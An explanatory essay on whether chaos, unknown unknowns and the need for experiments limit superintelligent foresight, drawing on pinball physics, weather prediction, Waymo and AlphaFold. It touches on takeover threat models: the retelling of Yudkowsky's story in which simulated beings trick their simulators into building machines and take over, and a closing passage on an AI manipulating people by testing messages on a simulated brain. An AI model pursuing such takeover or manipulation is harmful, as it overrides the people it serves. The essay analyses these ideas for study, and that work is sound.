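Heninger agrees that chaos makes some forecasts impossible for any mind, such as where a pinball will go after more than a few bounces. But he points out in his AI Impacts article that the best rule of thumb for a chaotic system can itself be hard to find, so doing as well as possible doesn't necessarily take less skill. Chaos instead reduces the benefit of each extra bit of intelligence.

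He also doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. He thinks the argument suggests that the difference in skill is smaller than one might expect, but "does not show that it is close to zero". A reader commented on the original essay that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that works, so its critics would have to rule out every one.

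### Risk, uncertainty and the wheel

Diminishing returns can affect forecasts even when a forecaster can name every possible outcome, but a separate argument concerns outcomes that nobody has named. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, which people can measure, from *uncertainty*, which they can't. An insurer with records of a million houses knows roughly how many will burn down next year, while a company launching a product unlike any other has no such records to work from. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, quote Knight's remark that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all".

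They use *Knightian uncertainty* roughly to mean unknown unknowns. Knight's category is wider, since it also covers events that everyone can name but nobody can assign a probability to, such as a war between two particular countries. Unlike an unmodelled contingency, such a war is listed among the model's possible events and lacks only a probability.

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, writing that "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event." This is a fair reply about the war, because someone who had to bet on it would have to settle on odds. But it doesn't cover events nobody has conceived of. Lehman and colleagues quote an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before anyone had thought of the wheel, nobody could discuss the chance of its invention, because "To identify a probability of inventing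 the wheel is to invent the wheel."

Before anyone invented the wheel, someone could still have given odds on an unspecified new way of moving things. That might have been wise, but it wouldn't have told a sledge maker how to prepare. Nobody can give odds on a specific invention until someone has thought of it, but better thinkers may think of it sooner, as they might have with the wheel.

### What evolution does differently

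Lehman and colleagues think that the standard mathematics of machine learning does not account for unknown unknowns. In reinforcement learning, engineers usually assume that a system will face the same environment after training as during it, that each practice episode ends cleanly, and that effects beyond a set period don't matter. They can vary the training conditions, but they have to think of the variations first. Lehman and colleagues call this approach "anticipate-and-train".

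The failures they describe include self-driving cars that falter over traffic lights carried in the back of a trailer. As of January 2025, they thought it extremely ambitious to expect a car trained only on American roads to drive in Britain without further training. People who learned to drive in America can drive in Britain, though not comfortably.

Evolution uses a process called "diversify-and-filter". It keeps producing different organisms, and those that can't cope with what happens next die out. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes in the ballast tanks of ships. Their ancestors had never lived in these lakes, but the mussels spread rapidly, outcompeted native species and clogged water intake pipes.

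Lehman and colleagues also warn that optimising for known risks can increase the damage from unknown ones. Their example is the mortgage crisis of 2007. Financial firms had assumed that large numbers of risky loans wouldn't fail together. Suppose two loans each have a 5% chance of default. The chance that both default is 0.25% if the defaults are unrelated, but 5% if a single cause ruins both borrowers. The more heavily a firm relies on the lower figure, the more it loses if the higher one is right.

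The paper criticises current methods, but its authors say they aren't sceptics about machine intelligence, and they see no reason why engineers couldn't build evolution's approach into machine learning. Evolution has no world model and foresees nothing. It copes with surprises by losing enormous numbers of organisms and species. An agent that wants to survive has to avoid being one of those losses, although it could run many small experiments and drop the ones that fail. Evolution therefore gives more support to the claim that success doesn't require a complete world model than to the claim that surprises will defeat a mind without one.

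### The uses of an engine block

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that nobody can list in advance all the uses of even a single object. An engine block can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts. Each use depends on what someone wants and what else is at hand. Nobody can deduce that the block will crack a coconut from the fact that it makes a good paperweight. As with Savage's picnic, no rule generates the whole list. The three conclude that organisms can find new uses in a way that algorithms can't, and that algorithms therefore can't achieve general intelligence.

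If the uses of an object can't all be listed, a complete world model is out of reach, because a rival might always find a use that nobody had considered. But finding a use when one is needed doesn't require a full list. People can't list every use of an engine block either, yet a hungry person with a coconut can work out that the block would crack it. A program could likewise describe the block by its weight, hardness and shape, and test whether a proposed use would work.

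Roli and his colleagues could answer that the program must first recognise that hardness is relevant. This is a real difficulty, but language models readily suggest unusual uses for household objects, so it is hard to maintain that no algorithm can find such uses. It is less clear whether they can find uses that don't derive from what people have written.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the more sweeping claim that no mathematical model can capture a complex system, such as a brain or a society, well enough to reproduce its behaviour in a computer. The parts of such a system can change how they interact, and its behaviour depends on context. Since a computer can run only mathematical models, Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machines will never match human intelligence, let alone exceed it.

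This conflicts with the case for diminishing returns, which assumes that models of complex systems work for a while. The atmosphere is a complex system, and weather models predict it usefully for days. Landgrebe and Smith can accept partial or approximate models, but the limits of foresight then depend on how good such models can become, which their general claim doesn't establish.

They also argued that machines wouldn't master human language, shortly before chatbots began to hold long and fluent conversations. They could reply that fluency isn't mastery. Still, engineers built the chatbots by training networks on a vast number of examples, without having to write down the laws of conversation first. The chatbots are useful even though they aren't complete models of how people talk.

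### Whether the arguments prove too much

If events outside any model made planning useless for a superintelligence, they would make it useless for human beings too. People live with chaotic weather, objects whose uses they can't list, and societies that no equation captures, yet they build railways and run vaccination campaigns. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that their limit applies only to computers, because brains don't work by running mathematical models. But people plan successfully without fully understanding their societies, so useful foresight can't require full understanding.

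This objection applies less to Barak and Edelman, because they never say that planning is useless. They also explain that people came so far in an unpredictable world because knowledge accumulated, as with air conditioning, while brains stayed much the same. By their figures, the scientific revolution helped increase economic output 10,000-fold and the distances we can measure a trillion-fold. But this doesn't show that better brains would have made little difference.

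A critic would need four further claims to show that a superhuman mind would gain little. People with ordinary AI tools would have to forecast almost as well as possible in the areas that decide who wins. The gains from better judgement over days and weeks would have to not accumulate over years, even for a mind that kept revising its plans. The mind would also have to lack any way around the unpredictable parts, such as the painted lines of Gwern's warehouse owners. And events that nobody had listed as possible would have to hurt the abler side at least as much as its opponents.

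Neither chaos nor the impossibility of a complete list implies any of these claims, which may hold in one area and fail in another. For example, nobody has much room to improve at predicting a fair roulette wheel, but a chemist looking for a better battery still has many materials to test.

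## The case that knowledge must wait for observation and experiment

A chemist looking for a better battery can think of more materials than anyone has time to make. A cleverer chemist would try the promising ones first and learn more from each result, but might still have to charge and drain a battery hundreds of times to see how well it lasts. Some writers think a superintelligence would be limited in much the same way, going far beyond us but only as fast as observations and experiments could supply it with facts.

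According to this middle position, thinking alone may not answer even a clear question about an ordinary fact, such as how many charges a battery will survive. The position doesn't depend on chaos, or on possibilities that nobody can list.

### Limits on any mind

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence.

| Limit | What it means |
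|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light, and a finite space can hold only so much information |
| Real time | If nobody can simulate an experiment accurately, it takes as long as it takes |
| Physical manipulation | Building things uses time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
| Ignorance | A mind's knowledge is incomplete and its measurements have finite precision |
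| Complexity | Some problems need more computation than any practical computer could do |
| Logic | No program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop |

Real time and ignorance matter most to the middle position. But the group warns that it is hard to tell from the six limits whether a particular feat is possible. Nobody can work out from the speed of light or the theory of computation whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Someone who claims that a plan would fail for lack of knowledge therefore has to name the missing fact and explain why the superintelligence couldn't get it in time. That may be possible for a battery, but nobody knows which facts are missing for ageing.

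An AI system could also gather facts in many places at once. Genewein and colleagues point out that its copies could act in the world in parallel and share their experiences almost directly. A thousand copies could run a thousand battery tests at once, but a year-long test would still take a year. The group also notes that watching others isn't always enough to learn how to act. For example, if doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, someone who only reads the records may conclude that the drug is deadly.

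### How much faster a fast thinker would work

Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer Anthropic, asks in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots doesn't help much once it has run out of planes. Extra intelligence may likewise add little when something else is in short supply.

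Amodei suggests five things that could limit what superhuman intelligence achieves. The outside world moves at its own speed, data may be lacking, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, human laws and habits are slow to change, and nothing can break the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger particle accelerator built sooner.

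Some simple arithmetic shows how waiting comes to dominate. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which people spend eight thinking and two waiting for experiments to finish. A mind that thinks a hundred times faster would need

8/100 + 2 = 2.08 years.

Infinitely fast thought would save only another month, so speed alone can't make the project more than five times faster. To do better, the mind would have to think well enough to need fewer experiments, run more of them at the same time or invent quicker ones.

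Amodei expects AI to make all of them. He thinks a limit that is hard in the short run may soften later, for example if researchers find a way to learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. He guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. But he is very sceptical that it could fit a hundred years into one, because some experiments have to follow others and many won't go right the first time.

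His optimism rests on where progress in biology comes from. He estimates that there is about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the progress. A small number of researchers make them, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

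Amodei describes all this as guesswork. Researchers who make one great discovery also tend to get better laboratories and more funding, which could help explain why they make another. And biologists were doing experiments throughout those 25 years, so a failure to think of the idea can explain only part of the delay. Still, if even a few such ideas could be found in published results, a superintelligence could make rapid progress before running any experiments of its own.

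Many biologists doubt that AI will transform their field, because they think it can analyse data but can't produce more data. Amodei replies that they are picturing a tool for data analysis, while he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments and directs lab robots or people to carry them out. This is a good answer to the claim that AI would add little, but it also implies that the virtual biologist would have to wait for the results.

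The recent feats Genewein and colleagues mention fit this picture fairly well. Many are in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. AI also helped translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Their example from medicine is a system whose AI agents compete to suggest new uses for existing drugs, and someone still has to test those suggestions on cells and patients. But quick checking also makes it easier to train AI systems on mathematics and programming, which may partly explain the pattern.

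### Simulating a rocket

A mind that could run its experiments inside a computer wouldn't have to wait for physical ones. Self-play at chess works this way because the simulator is the game itself. The journalist Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, accepts that simulation can also work for simple physical tasks. OpenAI trained software in a simulator to solve a Rubik's Cube, and the software then solved one with a physical robot hand, though with significant caveats.

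Lee thinks designing a rocket is much harder. Building and launching one involves thousands of steps, and a single mistake can destroy it. Someone might order a part that can't stand the heat, or forget that fuel sloshes in its tank and can push the rocket off course. A simulator could include the sloshing, but only if its designers knew it mattered, and if they knew that, they could have designed a better tank instead. They would probably leave out of the simulator the same dangers they had overlooked in the rocket.

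Lee's argument isn't quite right about sloshing, because a simulator that applied the laws of fluid motion to the fuel would show it moving around even if nobody had thought of that. The argument works better for the badly chosen part, since you can't work out from the laws of physics what someone ordered from a supplier. It also works for anything the designers leave out to save computation, and they have to leave out nearly everything, because nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom.

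### When the laws are known but the sums are too large

The cost of an exact simulation is clearest in quantum mechanics, whose equations describe how electrons behave in ordinary materials. The state of a group of electrons has a value for every combination of places where the electrons might be. Suppose a computer divides space very coarsely, with ten grid points along each of three axes. One electron then has 10<sup>3</sup> possible places, and a list of values for *N* electrons has

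(10<sup>3</sup>)<sup>*N*</sup> = 10<sup>3*N*</sup> entries.

A water molecule has ten electrons, so its list has 10<sup>30</sup> entries. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons and need 10<sup>84</sup> entries. Many of these are repeats because electrons are interchangeable, but removing the repeats still leaves about 10<sup>54</sup>, thousands of times the number of atoms in the Earth. A computer with a million times as much memory could store the full list for only two more electrons.

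Physicists get around this by solving easier equations that give roughly the right answer. They often want to know a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't have, which helps to determine the colour of an LED. An approximation that needs little computing time often puts the band gap at half its true value or less. One that needs more computing time does much better, but can still be wrong by around 10%.

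The better approximation soon takes a lot of computing time too. Suppose the faster method takes one minute for 100 electrons and its running time grows with the cube of their number, while the better method takes 100 minutes and its running time grows with the fourth power.

| Electrons | Cheap method | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
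| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

More computing power helps much more here than with the exact calculation. A computer a million times faster would finish the 19,000-year job in a week. A superintelligence might also find better approximations, and nobody knows how good they could get. Quantum computers may eventually handle some of these problems without writing out the list.

Whoever invents an approximation has to find out how far to trust it. When the exact answer is out of reach, that usually means comparing the approximation's results with measurements. Once physicists have checked a method on some crystals, they can use it to sort through hundreds of similar ones and make only the most promising few. Even then, a calculation for pure silicon doesn't fully describe a particular lump of silicon, because the lump contains impurities that somebody has to measure.

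### An elephant in the road

Traffic has no equations to approximate, so simulators rely on records of what drivers and pedestrians do. Lee's main example is Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. In 2021 Waymo said that its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. Lee argued that the simulator was as good as it was only because the company could compare it with those real miles.

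Waymo has since built a more ambitious simulator, which it announced in February 2026 after nearly 200 million driverless miles (Waymo, 2026). The simulator can show Waymo's cars a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, or an elephant. It can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a scene as a Waymo car would perceive it. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, so its engineers can rehearse situations that none of its cars has ever met.

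This weakens Lee's argument in one way, because a company can now practise for events its cars have never met on the road. But the simulator still relies on observation, because people had to film elephants and floods first, even if this footage covers much more than Waymo's own. The engineers also have to think of each event they want to simulate. And a video model can draw a convincing elephant but get its reaction to an approaching car wrong. Waymo's announcement includes many striking scenes but no measurements of how closely the simulated events match real ones.

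### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo cars froze mid-ride across the city, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and that they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. However, a car sometimes asks for confirmation before it goes ahead. With so many lights out at once, these requests came faster than Waymo could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power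 cuts.

A queue can become unmanageable quite suddenly. Suppose a company's staff can answer 60 requests a minute from its cars. If 50 requests arrive each minute, no car waits long, but if 90 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 every minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are in line and the last one faces a ten-minute wait. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company can learn little about a large power cut from a small one.

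Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, and pointed to the danger when driverless cars lose contact with the people who support them remotely. Waymo's account mentions only the backlog. In either case, the weak point was the link between the cars and the staff, and a simulator of what one car sees could show any number of failed traffic lights without revealing it. The new simulator came out two months later, so the power cut didn't test it.

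Waymo temporarily paused its service in the area, had the cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It then began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo suffered only a setback, but it learned by experiencing the power cut. It doesn't say whether anyone there had considered a failure on this scale, so we can't tell whether its planners had left the possibility out or had thought it too unlikely to prepare for.

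A superintelligence could well have spotted the problem in advance, since doing so required only the number of cars, the rate of requests and the number of staff. Somebody might find many dangers of this kind by thinking harder about the facts in a company's own records.

### How much three frames of an apple can reveal

People who expect much more from thought alone often cite Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, some growing brighter and some dimmer. After about seven weeks, people have received a message of 4,194,304 bits, roughly half a megabyte.

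Most of the world's best minds set to work on it. After some years, two theories remain. The message is either a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. Ten years after the first picture, a second arrives. Its first 128 bits fit the five-dimensional theory but look nothing like what the main automaton theories predicted. The third picture forces a major revision of the physics, but the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

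The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim beings who are running our universe as a simulation. The people of Earth eventually get onto the senders' internet and trick one of them into mixing the contents of vials, which then build tiny machines. The takeover lasts three days for the senders and half a billion years for the people of Earth.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its favourite one.

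He accepts that there is a limit to how much anyone can learn from a given amount of data, since one extra bit can't, on average, rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But the limit is high, because twenty well-chosen bits can pick out one possibility from about a million equally likely ones, and a single webcam frame contains far more than twenty bits. Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal that considers every computable hypothesis, would come much closer to the limit than any human scientist.

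A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of the bits in a video of an apple are no help. The first few frames reveal a lot, including that objects exist, have three dimensions and can accelerate. After that, each new frame mostly repeats the one before.

The frames also lack what a mind would need to discover Newton's law of gravity, let alone Einstein's. Under Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

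Two apples falling side by side would even look like evidence against Newton to a mind that knew nothing else, because they don't move toward each other. Many explanations fit the video better than a vast unseen planet. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. titotal illustrated the article with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without using Newton's law or Einstein's.

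The two writers disagree less than it seems. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence would think these theories are probably true, while Yudkowsky says only that it would have general relativity in mind. titotal's spaceship example supports Yudkowsky's claim, because Einstein built his theory on the idea that standing on a planet feels the same as standing in a steadily accelerating spaceship. A mind that took that example seriously might arrive at general relativity as one idea among many, but it still couldn't tell from three frames which idea was true.

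Yudkowsky's story also relies on observation more than its moral suggests. A planet full of Einsteins studies the first picture for years and can't choose between two theories until 128 new bits all but settle the matter. Later, the people of Earth read the senders' physics papers, learn more from the experiments than the senders had, and use this long record of laboratory work to build their machines.

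titotal agrees that an AI could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same information, but not without the experiments. A real AI system would begin with the internet rather than with three frames, and so with the results of centuries of experiments. titotal grants this too, but holds that some deductions would still be beyond it without the right equipment.

### Where a little data has been enough

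There are real cases in which someone has inferred a great deal from very little. The blogger Scott Alexander discusses one in an essay that appeared on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025). He begins with a chimpanzee that has climbed a tree and so feels safe from people. It could never have predicted ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, and a superintelligence might likewise do things that we consider impossible. Alexander uses this comparison to introduce a test of how well AI can play GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken.

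Identifying where a photograph of an ordinary field was taken requires surprisingly little information. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so picking one square ten kilometres across means choosing among about 1.5 million, which takes about 21 bits. A photograph contains millions of bits, so it can easily hold enough information to identify the place. The hard part is knowing which soils, plants and road markings belong to which places, and AI systems have learned that from an enormous number of pictures and descriptions that people had already collected. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a reply to the claim about the apple, argues more generally that a mind can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from somewhere else.

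AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, is another such case. Amodei points out that it far outperformed decades of careful physical modelling. Its developers trained it on well over 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had determined by experiment over about half a century. They also gave it the sequences of related proteins, which carry clues about which parts of a protein touch. It could then predict in minutes or hours a shape that might have taken a laboratory months or years to find.

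These cases suggest that a mind can infer a lot from a few new facts when it already knows many others about the same kind of thing. The chimpanzee comparison is a fair reason not to assume that we know every use for the facts we already have. But people built the first helicopters after a long series of machines that hardly flew, so we can't tell from the comparison how much experimenting a superintelligence could skip.

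A mind that reasons well from old facts can also go wrong without any sign that it has. By the 1840s astronomers had known for years that Uranus was straying slightly from the path predicted by Newton's laws. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used decades of observations of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the difference, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that spot on the first night they looked. Mercury was off course too, and in 1859 Le Verrier explained it in the same way, by proposing a planet closer to the sun, later called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it didn't exist, and Mercury's path was eventually explained by general relativity.

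## How far chaos limits prediction

Le Verrier was wrong about Mercury because Newton's law of gravity isn't quite right. Chaos can ruin a forecast even when the forecaster has the right law and applies it correctly, which is Heninger and Johnson's reply to Laplace. How soon the forecast fails depends on how fast the errors in the starting measurements grow.

### The growth of an error

Suppose that an error grows by a factor *g* at each step. An error of size *e* becomes *e* × *g* after one step and *e* × *g*<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* steps. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, which happens after

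*n* = ln(tolerable error / initial error) / ln *g*

steps, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Because of the logarithm, each tenfold improvement in the starting measurement adds the same number of steps. If errors double every day, measuring ten times more precisely adds 3.3 days to the forecast, and a hundred times adds 6.6. A forecaster who can predict ten days ahead with starting errors of one part in a thousand would need starting errors of one part in a million to predict twenty days ahead.

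### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In an article for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) applied this reasoning to a simplified pinball machine. The board is flat and frictionless. A ball bounces between three round disks, each with radius *R* = 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the others.

Imagine two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. They hit the first disk at slightly different points, where the directions of its curved surface differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time they have travelled the distance *L* to the next disk, the gap between them is at least

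(2*L*/*R*) × *d* = (2 × 5/2) × *d* = 5*d*.

An uncertainty of 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, about the width of an atom, therefore grows to 5<sup>12</sup> × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, or 2.4 cm, after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hit a disk in the centre, the other would miss it.

| Precision of the launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| A millimetre | 1.9 |
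| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6.2 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |
| A millionth of the width of an atom | 20.5 |

Between the last two rows, a million times more precision adds only ln(1,000,000)/ln 5 = 8.6 bounces.

Measurement limits the prediction, because the calculation is easy. Heninger points out that someone could trace the path with a straightedge and compass. A faster computer would only produce the same answer sooner. A superintelligence could still predict better than people, perhaps after eight bounces, by designing sharper cameras or machining the ball and board more precisely. But each further bounce would require five times more precision in everything that affects the ball's path.

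Eventually quantum mechanics would stop these improvements. According to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more precisely an object's position is defined, the less precisely its velocity is. Heninger says that this prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That seems too strict for something so heavy. If an 80-gram ball crosses the gap at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow a precision of about 10<sup>−17</sup> metres, ten million times finer than an atom. Before reaching the quantum limit, an engineer would have to deal with the heat-driven jiggling of the atoms in the ball and disks.

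This correction barely changes the conclusion, since ten million times more precision extends the prediction by only ten bounces. Describing the ball as a quantum wave wouldn't help either. Heninger explains that the wave spreads as fast as the ordinary error grows, until the ball could be almost anywhere on the board.

AI Impacts contrasts pinball with chess. A superhuman mind has a large advantage at chess but would have little at pinball, because no mind can plan the ball's path beyond a few bounces. It would also have little advantage at tic-tac-toe, because that game is too easy.

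That comparison concerns predicting the ball, which is only part of playing pinball. On LessWrong, readers of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* accepted the mathematics but denied that it limits a player's skill, since professionals score highly by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay added that a mind can be far more capable than humanity without being omniscient. His example was an AI system that could do the work of ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at a hundred times human speed, but still couldn't predict the twentieth bounce.

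### When exact knowledge isn't enough

If someone knew exactly how a pinball started, they could work out every later bounce. In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, the physicist Cristopher Moore (1990) described systems in which some questions would remain unanswerable even with exact knowledge of the starting state. He begins by showing that in ordinary chaos, a forecaster needs more digits of the starting number to look further ahead, but only has to read off the answer. For example, if each step multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by ten and drops the whole part, 0.7294 becomes 0.294 and then 0.94. The first digit after a hundred steps is the 101st digit of the starting number.

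In Moore's systems, the digits also change by fixed rules as they move. He showed that a single particle bouncing between curved mirrors could follow such rules and so act as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The particle's starting position encodes the program and its data, and the program finishes if the particle reaches a certain region.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. If there were such a method, someone could write a program that applied the method to itself and then did the opposite of what the method predicted. So no general method can tell, for every starting position, whether Moore's particle will ever reach the region. Even the particle's long-run averages can be impossible to compute.

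Moore thought a particle moving on a flat table might be too simple to act as a general-purpose computer. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) proves that one particle on a flat table with fixed walls can do so. However, some of the walls need infinitely many ripples, so nobody could build the table.

The physicist David Wolpert called such results profound but told Quanta Magazine that they "ultimately have no implications for humans", because real experiments never involve infinite precision or memory. Moore disagrees with this dismissal of infinity. Scientists already rely on idealised infinite systems, for example when they treat the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody can follow every molecule.

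Even in the idealised systems, the result applies only to questions about whether something will *ever* happen. Anyone who knows the exact starting state can simulate the first million steps to see what happens in them. The result also rules out only a method that works in every case. Moore's example of a hard case was a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. In 1990 nobody knew whether it would stop, but Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, showed that it never will. Undecidability therefore gives no reason to think a superintelligence would fail at a particular forecast for next month.

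### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the classic real-world example of chaos. Heninger and Johnson say that beyond about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere are less accurate than historical averages for the same place. They also note that forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem gets exponentially harder.

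Many scientists put the ultimate limit of weather prediction at about two weeks and credit the figure to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Charney's group had found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

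In 1969, Lorenz gave a reason to think that better measurements couldn't push the limit back indefinitely. In Heninger's pinball machine, each fivefold gain in precision lets us predict one more bounce. But in the atmosphere, errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and then spread to those larger systems. Measuring ever smaller features therefore extends the forecast by less and less time.

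With invented numbers, suppose that an error takes five days to spread from large weather systems to the largest patterns on the map. Suppose also that each halving of the size of the features makes the next stage 63% as long, roughly as a standard theory of turbulence suggests. However fine the measurements, the forecast can't last longer than

5 + 3.2 + 2.0 + 1.3 + … = 13.5 days.

Lorenz later acknowledged that his 1969 model left out important processes. Models that include them give somewhat longer limits. One group estimated that cutting the errors in today's starting data to a tenth would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. When other researchers ran detailed models twice from almost identical starting states, the two runs took about 17 days to become completely different outside the tropics and more than 20 days in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts can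 extend some forecasting skill to about 23 days.

### Forecasts made after the event

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to predict the weather from decades of past records. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. Since they knew what the weather had done, they could calculate which small changes to each starting state would have made the forecast more accurate. They made those changes and repeated the process many times.

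The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, but they cut the ten-day error by 86% on average and by at least 77%. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days and practically useful skill for 27.5.

These were *hindcasts*, meaning forecasts made after the event. Chaos makes it easier to work out the starting state from a known outcome. Anyone who sees where a pinball ends up after twelve bounces can work out its launch very precisely, because each bounce magnifies the effect of any difference in the launch. The adjustment had also used the actual weather of the first 32 days, so the skill lasted only about a day beyond the data used. When Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting states to fit just 14 days, the hindcasts beat ordinary forecasts until about day 30. Roughly two more weeks of skill would be expected, because a hindcast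 that closely matches the real weather on day 14 is much like a new forecast issued that day.

The long hindcasts were still surprising because GraphCast used a grid with points about 110 km apart at the equator, which is too coarse to represent a thunderstorm. If errors in such small features ruin every forecast within two weeks, a model this coarse should not match the real weather for a month from any starting state. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small features may affect large ones less than Lorenz thought.

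Another explanation is that the changes compensated for faults in GraphCast. A starting state contains millions of numbers, so there are many ways to adjust it to offset a model's faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the improved starting states into a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error on day four fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim (2026) examined this explanation in a second paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting state alone and instead adjusted a small part of GraphCast's internal workings, again using the known outcome. Over ten days, this worked almost as well as adjusting the starting state.

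| What they adjusted | Average reduction in GraphCast's error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
| Model only | 76% |
| Both together | 80% |
| Model only, with a new correction each day | 87% |

A good fit therefore can't show whether the original forecast failed because its starting state was wrong or because its model was. In another test, the two researchers kept a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. By a different measure of error, the benefit of the new starting states to GraphCast fell from 79% to 31%, which suggests that much of the original gain was specific to GraphCast. The researchers now say they are less certain that the 30-day hindcasts show a longer natural limit.

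*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) proposes that the two-week limit applies to predicting the full state of the atmosphere, and that some atmospheric features may be predictable for longer. It also notes that researchers had achieved the long hindcasts only with GraphCast.

Forecasters already adjust their starting states to fit recent observations, but Vonich and Hakim's method also needs observations from the month being predicted, so it can't produce a month-long forecast in advance. They say finding such starting states in real time remains an open problem. A superintelligence might be able to forecast beyond two weeks, but it would need another way to find the right starting state.

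### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and choosing the most effective one.

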